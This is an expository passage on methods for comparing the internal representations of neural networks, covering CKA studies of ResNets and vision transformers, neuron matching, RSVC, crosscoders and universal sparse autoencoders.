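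A small number of images can have this effect because variance depends on the square of the activations. If 1% of the images activate a layer 30 times as strongly as the others, all in the same direction, that direction accounts for about 90% of the layer's variance. This resembles case B of the four-photograph example, where a strong shared concept hid a difference in a weak one. A bright square shows that the layers share their strongest direction, but that direction may reflect only the background colour of a few images.

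The block structure also wasn't necessary for good performance. During training, Nguyen and colleagues penalised a layer's first principal component whenever it explained more than 20% of the layer's variance. This removed the block structure without reducing accuracy.

### The 2021 comparison

Raghu and colleagues compared two ResNets, with 50 and 152 layers, to four vision transformers: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches. Each transformer also has a classification token, CLS, that corresponds to no patch. The transformer predicts the image's class from this token.

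Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, but some experiments used networks trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million. The researchers estimated CKA from 10,240 images in batches of 1,024, repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Using batches as small as 128, or only 2,560 images, made no noticeable difference.

The ResNet heatmaps fell into stages, with low similarity between early and late layers. But in the transformer heatmaps, which showed a fairly uniform grid, even the lowest and highest layers were similar.

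In heatmaps comparing the two architectures, roughly the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 resembled only about the lowest 25 of ViT-B/32, counting every intermediate step as a layer. In the largest pair, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 were most similar to the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. The upper half of the ResNet resembled roughly the next third of the transformer, and the transformer's highest layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layer.

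CKA showed that the transformers' representations changed less with depth and that the transformers reached ResNet-like representations in fewer layers. CKA alone could not explain either finding, or rule out that a few dominant images made the transformers' layers look alike, as happened in the large ResNets.

Later work with a different measure supports the main contrast. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, took each image's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how near that neighbour was in another. This measure uses only the ranks of distances, so a few images with very strong activations influence it much less. The arrangement of the images changed smoothly from layer to layer in three transformers, but irregularly in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

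Mahaut and Baroni's results also show that architecture is only part of the explanation. Versions of ConvNeXt trained with other objectives changed much more smoothly, though still less so than most of the transformers. Layers at the same relative depth usually matched best across architectures, whereas in the 2021 study the ResNets needed a larger share of their layers than the transformers did to reach the same point. The two studies used different convolutional networks, which may explain this difference.

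*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared each token's activations between layers by cosine similarity and found that many vision transformers pass through a few distinct phases. Layers within a phase were similar, but similarity dropped at the boundaries, so the layers of these networks are not entirely uniform.

### Local and global attention

One possible reason the early layers differ is that a transformer can use the whole image from the start. To see whether it does, Raghu and colleagues measured attention distance. An attention layer has several heads, and each head assigns weights to the patches it draws on. A head's attention distance is the weighted average distance, in pixels, between a patch and the patches it draws on. The researchers averaged this distance over 5,000 images.

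In the lowest layers, some attention heads drew mainly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all of them drew on the whole image. CKA scores could not have revealed this, because they don't measure where in the image a layer gets its input.

Raghu and colleagues then used CKA to relate attention distance to the difference between the architectures. They selected groups of heads in the transformer's first block, ranging from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so access to the whole image is associated with representations less like the ResNet's. The test only selects part of a layer's activations and doesn't change how the network runs, although the paper calls it interventional.

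They also measured effective receptive fields, the areas of the image that influence a given position in a layer. They used 32 images to calculate how strongly each pixel affected the activations at the centre of the layer. The fields grew gradually in ResNets. Transformers had larger fields than ResNets in the early layers, and these became global about halfway through the network, although the central patch kept a strong influence.

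Whether a ViT's last layers attend only globally depends on how it was trained, not on the architecture alone. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViTs trained in six ways. All of them had more global heads in the first few layers than in layers 3 to 6, so attention does not simply widen with depth. In the last layers, four of them had only global heads, as in the 2021 study. The other two, which had learned by reconstructing missing parts of images, still had a mixture of local and global heads there.

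### Skip connections

Skip connections could explain why a transformer's lowest and highest layers are similar. They run around both the attention and feed-forward steps, so each step adds an update to its input instead of replacing it. If the update is small, the output will resemble the input whatever the update contains.

Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the input with the size of the update, ‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖. The ratio was much higher in the transformer than in the ResNet, so more of the representation passed through unchanged. In the first half of the transformer, the CLS token changed little while the patch tokens changed a lot, and the pattern reversed in the second half.

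The researchers then trained new transformers with the skip connections removed from one block. The heatmap showed very little similarity between the layers before that block and the layers after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This is strong evidence that skip connections produce the uniform grid, because the grid disappeared when they were removed. But the researchers removed them before training, so the experiment doesn't show which information skip connections carry in an ordinary trained network.

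The reversal between tokens may also explain why the highest transformer layers matched no ResNet layer. Raghu and colleagues thought these layers mainly change the CLS token, which a ResNet does not have. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that most of this change can be delayed until the end of the network. When they kept the CLS token apart from the patches until the last of the 12 blocks in a ViT-B/16, the network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally.

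### Spatial information

If patch tokens change little in the upper layers, they may still carry information about their own part of the image, which matters for tasks such as locating objects. Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare one token in the last block with the original image patches at every position. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, and tokens from the edge were also similar to other edge patches. In the ResNet's last layer, representations matched their positions much less closely.

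Attention alone may not explain why the transformer preserved position better than the ResNet, because the two networks also classified differently. The ResNet had learned to classify from an average over all positions, and the transformer from its CLS token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer with averaging instead, it lost much of its localisation. This showed that the classification method was partly responsible for the difference, which CKA had measured correctly but could not explain without the second trained network.

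They also trained simple classifiers to name the object in an image from a single token. The classifiers did poorly on the upper-layer patch tokens of the standard transformer and well on those of the ResNet and the averaging transformer. This fits the idea that the standard transformer's patch tokens stay local.

Ghiasi and colleagues disagree with Raghu and colleagues about the last layer. Ghiasi's group applied the transformer's own classifier, without retraining, to one patch token at a time and got an average accuracy of 75.75%, so each token in that layer evidently contained information about the whole image. The results may not conflict directly, because the two studies used different transformers and Raghu's group trained its classifiers on only ten images per class. Both studies found that the layers before the last preserve spatial information.

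Position information doesn't survive in every token, though. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and found that about 2% of its patch tokens had unusually large activations. These tokens mostly came from plain background areas. A linear classifier could identify the position of only 22.8% of them, compared with 41.7% of normal tokens. However, they were more useful than normal tokens for classifying the whole image. The network seems to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Adding a few spare tokens removed the effect.

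In their 2023 paper, the effect appeared only in the larger versions of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues also found such tokens in small versions of other vision transformers, so size alone does not explain them.

### Training-set size

Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers on parts of JFT-300M and used CKA to compare each layer with the same layer of one trained on the full dataset. The lower layers were already very similar with a small part of the data, which the paper gives as 3% in one place and 10% in another. The higher layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger ViT-L/16.

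CKA shows here that the representations differ, but not that those learned from more data are better. To test whether they are, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the layers of their larger transformers. Even at the middle layers, the classifiers were about 30 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet classes when the transformer had been trained on JFT-300M rather than only on ImageNet.

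Attention distance suggested one way the additional data helped. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 developed local heads in their early layers when trained on JFT-300M, but when trained on ImageNet alone they did not, and they were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 developed local heads and performed about equally well with either dataset. Early local processing, which convolutional networks have by design, therefore seems useful to transformers too. This evidence is only correlational, because no experiment changed the local heads themselves.

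Vision transformers can also learn local heads without a large dataset. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a training procedure that included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, the attention distance of the most local head fell from 0.316 to 0.008 of the image's diagonal. Strongly local heads appeared in every version of the procedure with CutMix and in none without it. They did not test large transformers, where CutMix may not have the same effect.

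### Which visual features the networks share

The 2021 study explained a good deal about how information moves through the two architectures, but little about which visual features they represent. It did not establish whether the early layers of both contain the same detectors for edges or colours, or what the transformers' global heads respond to. Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that CKA reduces a comparison to one number and that finer methods might reveal more.

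*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) makes the same point about a single transformer. It uses CKA to compare one layer from early in training with every layer at every later stage. The scores follow the general trend, but they don't show the many different ways individual features change.

Ghiasi and colleagues later looked at features more directly by generating images that strongly activated particular neurons in vision transformers. They found a progression from textures to parts to whole objects, as in convolutional networks. But the transformers depended less on fine detail than convolutional networks did, and classified images better when only the background was visible.

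Mahaut and Baroni labelled images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, and checked how often neighbouring images in a layer shared a label. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of neighbours shared a label, compared with about 15% by chance. The share fell in the late layers of the two networks trained to classify images, a ViT and ConvNeXt, but stayed high in the two transformers trained in other ways. So for these simple features, the training objective mattered more than the architecture.

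These studies describe broad kinds of features, so they don't show whether a particular concept in one network, such as a ResNet-50's concept of barbells, has a counterpart in a particular transformer.

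## The case for comparing concept by concept

Researchers who compare networks concept by concept want to know which concepts two networks share and which only one of them has. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that measures such as CCA and CKA show how similar two representations are, but not in what ways or why.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also argue that if one network relies on a concept that another lacks, this difference may explain why the two classify some photographs differently. A person can look at the photographs that activate the concept and judge whether the explanation makes sense.

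Comparing networks concept by concept requires a unit smaller than a layer. The simplest candidate is the neuron, and the first large comparison of this kind started with neurons.

### Matching single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional networks with the same architecture on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached about 59% accuracy. For each neuron in one network (here, a filter applied at every position in the image), they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

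In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well, and a larger share of their neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The networks had either learned different features or spread the same features over their neurons differently. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, leaving one neuron unmatched.

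To find out which, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activations in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. These features are therefore spread over a few neurons rather than the whole layer. If one layer had been an arbitrary rotation of the other, accurate predictions would have needed nearly all the neurons.

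In layers 3 to 5, where matching had worked worst, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. The experiment therefore did not settle the question for those layers.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for matching neurons in networks that differ much more. They used five networks that analyse images and three that generate them. The first five had learned in different ways, including from class labels, captions and images alone. The researchers ran 1,600 generated images through the networks and correlated the neurons' activation maps, which record how strongly a neuron responds at each position. Two neurons matched if each was among the five most correlated with the other. They kept the generator's neurons that had a match in every network they were comparing, and merged duplicates.

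The matching typically found about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish, they included the fish itself, the head and hand of the person holding it, and general properties such as contours and shading. The matches also helped a generator reconstruct photographs. When the researchers required the generator's matched neurons to respond like their partners in the other networks, the average quality of 5,000 reconstructions rose from 14.0 to 15.4 decibels. This suggests that the matched neurons carry much the same information about what is where in an image.

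The method finds what networks share, but it does not measure how much they differ. Its matching rule is also relative, so it can return pairs even when no good match exists. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing pairs of same-size Pythia language models trained from different random seeds and counting neurons that were each other's closest match.

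| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Training produces most of the matches, but a smaller share of neurons match in larger models. In this comparison, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power 0.68. For other language and vision models, the exponent was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

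Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to superposition. In their model, each of the most important features has a neuron mostly to itself, so other networks develop a similar neuron. Less important features share neurons, and each network mixes them differently. As networks grow, the number of mixed features grows faster than the number of separate ones.

One test fits this account. The researchers used a single shared neuron that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no match scored 0.09. This one example shows how selective a shared neuron can be.

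If only 5% of neurons have a match, comparing single neurons leaves out most of the network. Features that share neurons might still match across networks as directions in activation space, which researchers can find with dictionary learning.

### How RSVC compares concepts

Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC), a method by Kondapaneni and colleagues, builds a dictionary of concepts for one network and tests whether the other network's activations can predict them. For example, it can compare a ResNet-50 with the small vision transformer ViT-S on the ImageNet class "barbell".

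The researcher collects the photographs that either network classifies as barbells, including misclassified ones, and cuts each into 16 evenly spaced patches. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels is more likely than a whole photograph to show only one thing, such as a hand or a weight plate. The researcher enlarges each patch to the networks' normal input size and records the activations it produces, usually in the last layer before classification.

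The next step factorises the ResNet's activation matrix as A ≈ UW, where W contains ten concept vectors and U contains the strength of each concept in each patch. For ResNets, neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so the method describes a patch as a sum of parts. Transformers have negative activations, so for them only U must be non-negative.

The researcher then tries to predict one column of U, say the strengths of a concept for hands lifting a barbell, from the transformer's activations on the same patches. If aᵢ is the transformer's activation vector for patch i and uᵢ is the strength of the ResNet's concept in that patch, the regression chooses the weights w that minimise

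(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ · w − uᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and λ is 0.1. As in *Convergent Learning*, the penalty favours predictions that use few neurons. The similarity score is the correlation between the concept's predicted and actual strengths on photographs not used to fit the regression. A score near 1 means the transformer's activations predict the concept well, and a score near 0 means they don't predict it at all. The method then repeats the process in the other direction, with the transformer's concepts as the targets.

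A simpler method is to factorise both networks' activations and correlate the two sets of concepts directly. Kondapaneni and colleagues use this for quick comparisons of many layers, but it can underestimate similarity. If one set has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout while the other has a separate concept for each, neither matches the combined concept well, even though both networks represent ears and snouts. Regression avoids this problem because it can combine any of the other network's neurons, but it is slower. Comparing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card, including calculating each concept's importance.

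Importance measures how much a concept contributes to the network's decision. The researcher increases the concept strengths from zero to their actual values in 30 steps and averages how sensitive the class output is to each concept over these steps. Multiplying this average by the concept's actual strength gives its contribution.

The last step, the replacement test, checks whether errors in the predicted concept strengths change the ResNet's output. The researcher replaces one column of U with the strengths predicted from the transformer, multiplies by W to rebuild the ResNet's activations, and passes them to the ResNet's final classification step. If the output changes, the transformer's version of the concept can't fully replace the ResNet's. Even predictions made from the ResNet's own activations are imperfect, so the researcher compares this change with the change those predictions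 cause.

### A planted concept

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether RSVC could find a difference they had deliberately created between two ResNet-18s. They trained both networks to identify bird species and pasted a small pink square onto some of the photographs. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a kind of duck, and on no other species, so it helped identify eiders. For the other, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it gave no information about the species.

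Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test photographs. The first network had a concept that responded mainly to the pink square, and predicting that concept from the second network's activations gave a similarity of about 0. Two other eider concepts, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for water, had high similarity. RSVC therefore found the planted difference without marking these two concepts as different.

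The test is easy because the square looks like nothing else in the photographs and training encouraged the second network to ignore it. It also doesn't cover the harder case of a network that represents the square but doesn't use it.

### Four pairs of vision networks

Kondapaneni and colleagues then applied RSVC to four pairs of ordinary networks. One pair was DINO and MAE, vision transformers first trained without labels, MAE by reconstructing missing parts of images. The researchers trained both further to identify bird species before comparing them.

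| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% and 71.2% |

Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets also had many concepts with low similarity, but most of these contributed little to the networks' decisions. A few concepts had low similarity and high importance, meaning that one network relied on something that the other network's activations could not predict. Such concepts appeared in every pair except DINO and MAE.

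In the replacement test, replacing an unimportant concept did not change the output, even when the prediction was poor. For important concepts, the output changed more as similarity fell. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the networks differ mainly in many concepts of medium similarity and importance, and only occasionally because one network lacks a concept altogether.

DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for a control pair, two copies of DINO whose training on birds used different random seeds. In other controls, similarity fell as the networks' training differed more. Two ResNet-18s trained on the same birds with different seeds had very similar concepts. Leaving 169 classes of water birds out of one network's training reduced the similarity only slightly, while adding photographs of cars reduced it much more. The concepts differed most when one network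 had first been trained on ImageNet.

However, the number of unshared concepts depends partly on the method. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. RSVC can therefore suggest which concepts two networks don't share, but it can't give a definitive count.

### The barbell concept

Few concepts have both low similarity and high importance. One is the ResNet-50's concept for barbells, which responds mostly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. ViT-S's activations predict it poorly.

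Looking only at the photographs that most activate a concept can hide such a difference. The regression penalises squared errors, so its fit depends most on the largest values. As a result, a predicted concept can share its top photographs with the real one and still be unrelated to it on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also look at the patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low.

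For the barbell concept, the predictions were too high for weight plates and other gym equipment, and too low for patches with hands, people or squat racks. The researchers conclude that ViT-S does not represent "hands lifting weights" as a separate feature. It seems to represent the equipment, and the regression used that instead.

Other pairs showed similar differences. ViT-S has a concept for strawberries mixed with other fruit that the ResNet-50 could not reproduce. DINO has a concept for the tail of a blue jay, and predictions of it from MAE's activations were too high for seemingly random images. The researchers chose these examples partly because they are easy to interpret, so they show what RSVC can find but not how often it finds differences this clear. Lacking a concept also doesn't make a network worse at recognising the class. A network can recognise a barbell in many ways, and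 ViT-S is slightly more accurate than the ResNet-50 overall.

### Reading out a concept is not the same as using it

A high RSVC score shows that a weighted sum of one network's activations follows a concept found in the other, but not that the first network uses that information. In the bird example, network A had a sky concept that it didn't use.

The replacement test changes the ResNet's activations by replacing one of its concepts with a prediction from ViT-S, then measures the ResNet's output. The importance score also describes only the ResNet. Neither shows whether ViT-S uses the concept. To find that out, a researcher would have to change the activations of ViT-S.

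A score below 1 is also ambiguous, because the regression is linear. In the earlier example of one neuron that stores two rare properties, the best linear decoder recovers only half of each property's variance, so the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. RSVC would score each property as only moderately similar, even though the network stores it almost completely.

This matters less in the last layer before classification, where Kondapaneni and colleagues did most of their tests. The network's final step is linear too, so information that a linear regression can't find there is also hard for the network to use. Later nonlinear steps could still extract such information from earlier layers.

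### When separate dictionaries hide a difference

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) later pointed out another weakness of comparing concepts. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, then compared the network early in training, when it was 94% accurate, with the final network, which was 98% accurate. They extracted three concepts from each version and displayed the images that activated each concept most. The two sets of images were practically indistinguishable.

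The difference lay in ambiguous digits, which activated the concepts only weakly and so never appeared among the top images. Sparse autoencoders and ordinary clustering did not reveal it either. In another test, the researchers described each bird photograph by its scores on 112 properties, then made a second version of these descriptions without "spotted wing". The concepts they displayed, extracted separately from each version, still looked the same and had nothing to do with spots.

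In Case B of the four-photograph example, a strong shared concept similarly hid a difference in a weak one. Comparing concepts instead of whole layers doesn't solve this problem if the researcher looks only at the strongest examples of each concept. RSVC's regression uses all the patches, so this criticism applies less to its scores than to the images people use to interpret them.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona instead propose a method called RDX. For every image, it ranks the other images by distance in each network, then looks for groups that are close together in one network but not in the other. It does this without extracting concepts from each network separately. On the digits, it found certain styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the early network confused and the final one kept apart. Like representational similarity analysis, RDX starts from distances between inputs, but it produces a set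 of images instead of a score.

### Concepts as curved clusters

RSVC treats a concept as a direction in activation space. But photographs of one kind of bird in different poses might lie along a curve that no single direction describes. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines concepts as nonlinear manifolds, curved surfaces that groups of inputs lie on or near. The closer an input is to the surface, the more strongly it belongs to the concept.

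With this definition there are no concept vectors to correlate, so Vielhaben and colleagues compare how the two networks group the inputs. Their measure generalises the Rand index, a standard way to compare two clusterings. The Rand index is the share of input pairs that both clusterings put in the same cluster or both put in different clusters.

The index can be extended to partial membership by replacing "same cluster" with a degree of togetherness. If pₖ(x) is the degree to which input x belongs to concept k, and each input's degrees add up to 1, one common choice is

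E(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x′)|.

E is 1 for two inputs with identical memberships and 0 for two that share no concept. The generalised index is 1 minus the average difference between the two networks' values of E over all pairs of inputs. If every input belongs fully to one concept, the index equals the ordinary Rand index.

On its own, the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree is another single number, and it can be misleadingly high. With ten equally large clusters in each network, two unrelated clusterings agree on about 82% of pairs, mostly because both put the two items in separate clusters.

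Vielhaben and colleagues therefore split the index into contributions from pairs of concepts, one from each network. Suppose each photograph belongs fully to one cluster, and one network puts 100 photographs of gulls in a single cluster while another divides them into 60 gulls in flight and 40 on the ground. The first network's cluster contains 4,950 pairs of photographs. The second network keeps 1,770 of these pairs together in its flight cluster and 780 in its ground cluster, and separates the other 2,400. The total index shows only that the networks disagree about some pairs of photographs, but the contributions show that one concept in the first network corresponds to two in the second.

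Vielhaben and colleagues checked their definition by comparing neighbouring layers, which should have similar concepts because a transformer's representation usually changes only a little from one layer to the next. Curved concepts did better on this check than linear ones. That is a reason to prefer them for this kind of comparison, but it doesn't prove the researchers' hypothesis that networks organise information in curved clusters.

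They then compared four vision transformers whose training ranged from fully supervised, with a label for every image, to self-supervised, with no labels. The representations of the more supervised networks tended to group inputs less clearly by meaning. One possible reason is that a network trained on labels needs only to keep the classes apart, and gains little from placing related classes close together. Mahaut and Baroni's results for edges, colour and texture in late layers are consistent with this. However, four networks are too few to establish a general rule, especially if their training also differed in other ways.

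### The four photographs again

The four-photograph example shows how much a concept-by-concept comparison depends on the definition of a concept. In case A, both layers contain "blue" and "hooked" but at different strengths, with X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [u₁, 10u₂], and CKA is 0.02. In case B, X is the same, but Y = [10u₁, u₃] contains "sky" instead of "hooked", and CKA is 0.9999.

Suppose a researcher has found the concepts u₁ and u₂ in X and predicts them from Y, using a regression like RSVC's but without the penalty. In case A, u₁ is Y's first neuron and u₂ is 0.1 times Y's second, so the regression predicts both perfectly. In case B, u₁ is 0.1 times Y's first neuron, but u₂ is uncorrelated with both neurons. The best prediction for u₂ ("hooked") is then the same value for every photograph, which scores 0.

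Comparing clusters gives a different result. Sorting each layer's photographs into two clusters by distance groups them by colour in X. In case A, it groups them by beak in Y, so the two clusterings agree on only two of the six pairs. In case B, it groups them by colour in Y as well, so the clusterings agree on every pair.

| Comparison | Case A: same concepts, different strengths | Case B: different weak concept |
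|---|---|---|
| Regression score for "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| Regression score for "hooked" | 1 | 0 |
| Rand index with two clusters | 0.33 | 1 |

The regression identifies the shared concepts and the missing one because it can give a weak neuron a large weight. The Rand index ranks the two cases in the same order as CKA because the clusters depend on distances, which the strong concept dominates. Adding RSVC's penalty would not change the scores here, because RSVC first rescales every neuron and concept to the same variance, so weak neurons don't need larger weights.

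Because the regression's weights can take any values, it can overfit. If Y had three independent neurons, the regression could fit any concept perfectly on four photographs, just as CCA gives a score of 1 for any two such layers. RSVC therefore calculates its scores on photographs that were not used to fit the regression.

The regression scores also depend on the researcher having found the right concepts. Suppose the factorisation of X had returned the mixtures u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, which span the same space as u₁ and u₂. In case A, both scores would still be 1. In case B, Y could predict only the "blue" half of each mixture, so both scores would be 0.71. The two layers would then appear to share two concepts moderately well, when in fact they share one completely and differ in the other.

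## Learning one set of concepts for several networks

RSVC finds concepts in one network and then looks for them in the other, so its results depend on which concepts the first step finds. Training a separate SAE on each network adds another difficulty, because entry 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to entry 12 in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes this problem for researchers following concepts through training, who cannot directly compare features if they train a new SAE for each saved copy of the network.

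Researchers can match the entries afterwards, or they can train one dictionary for all the networks from the start.

### Matching SAE features and scoring them with SVCCA

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched the entries of existing SAEs for several pairs of language models. They ran the same text through both models and paired each entry in one SAE with the entry in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that shared an entry with another pair. About 10–30% of the pairs remained.

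Next they applied SVCCA to the dictionaries instead of the activations. Each row of the two matrices then holds the dictionary vector of one paired feature, rather than the responses to one input. A high score therefore means that features are arranged similarly in the two models, up to a linear map.

The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two Google language models of different sizes. Random pairings scored 0.009. RSA, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, still far above the random score.

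Groups of related features also matched. In two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs, and 228 time features scored 0.59, compared with 0.05. The shuffled score is higher for the smaller group, probably because a few features are easier to fit by chance. A small group's score is therefore hard to interpret without its shuffled score.

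The 0.70 score covers only the features that had a good match. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation and padding features raised the scores considerably. They also found that well-matched features can still score low. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of 0.03. Two models can therefore have features that respond to the same words but are arranged differently in each model.

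### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided matching altogether. Their crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds the activations of several layers or networks at once. If a and b are the activations of networks A and B for the same input, the crosscoder computes a single list of concept strengths, often called a code:

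f = ReLU(V₁a + V₂b + c).

Each network has its own dictionary vectors for turning f back into activations. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ (‖wᵢ‖ + ‖zᵢ‖),

where â and b̂ are the rebuilt activations, and wᵢ and zᵢ are the vectors for concept i in A and B. If only A has a concept, its vector in B can shrink to zero. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors therefore shows whether the crosscoder treats a concept as shared.

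The form of the penalty affects which concepts are shared. With the plain sum ‖wᵢ‖ + ‖zᵢ‖, if a concept has a vector of length 1 in A, adding one of length 1 in B doubles the penalty. With √(‖wᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²), the penalty would rise only from 1 to 1.41, which would favour shared concepts. Lindsey and colleagues used the plain sum, and suggest the alternative when finding network-specific concepts is unimportant.

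In case B of the four-photograph example, a crosscoder could learn "blue" with a vector in both layers, "hooked" with a vector only in X, and "sky" with a vector only in Y. But "hooked" accounts for 1/101 of the variance in X, so leaving it out would add about 1% to the relative error for that layer. Crosscoders can therefore represent a difference in a weak concept, but training only weakly favors learning it.

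Crosscoders also allow for differences in superposition, which SVCCA does not, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. Suppose networks A and B each store the same five independent, equally common features as the corners of a pentagon, but features at neighbouring corners in A are two corners apart in B. With enough inputs, every neuron in A is uncorrelated with every neuron in B, so CCA and linear CKA are 0 although the networks contain the same features. A crosscoder can represent all five features as shared because it learns a separate vector for each feature in each network.

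Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million concepts on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The concepts fell into three clear groups by the lengths of their vectors in the two models. Between 4,000 and 5,000 belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and the rest were shared. Almost all the shared concepts had similar vectors in both models, but a few thousand had vectors with a very low or negative correlation. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning gave these concepts a new use.

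They call these results preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the concepts that belonged to only one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such concepts tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, so some may not be real differences between the models.

Another crosscoder covered ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share concepts, as did the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared a group of concepts distinct from those of the smallest model. A layer similarity score could also have shown that the middle layers differ, but a crosscoder lists the concepts responsible. The researchers had not yet examined those concepts.

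### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder's code combines evidence from every network, so it does not show whether B's activations alone would have been enough to detect a concept. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead compute the code from one network at a time. At each training step, they pick a network i at random, encode its activations Aᵢ, and use the code to rebuild the activations of every network. The loss is

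Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Eᵢ(Aᵢ)Dⱼ‖,

where Eᵢ is the encoder of network i and Dⱼ is the dictionary of network j. The encoder keeps only the largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

They trained a dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the last layers of three vision transformers. One was a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, another was DINOv2, and the third was SigLIP, which learned from images with captions. For each concept, they calculated the share pᵢ of its activations that came from each network, and from these the entropy

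H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 3.

H is 1 if a concept is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts had values near 1. Another group had values around 0.6, close to the 0.63 expected for a concept that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third.

A concept can be active equally often in each network but on different images, so the researchers also measured how often it was active in all three at once. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened in 50–80% of the cases where one network activated the concept. The average over a wider set of concepts was lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT.

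Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. They counted how often each concept was active in all three networks, and among concepts with a count of at least 1,000, the count had a correlation of 0.89 with importance. Part of this correlation follows from how they defined the two quantities. They measured importance by a concept's average contribution to the rebuilt activations, and a concept that is active often tends to have both a larger average and a higher count.

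Some concepts were active only in DINOv2, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point and scenes photographed at an angle. This fits its training, which rewarded similar representations for different crops of an image.

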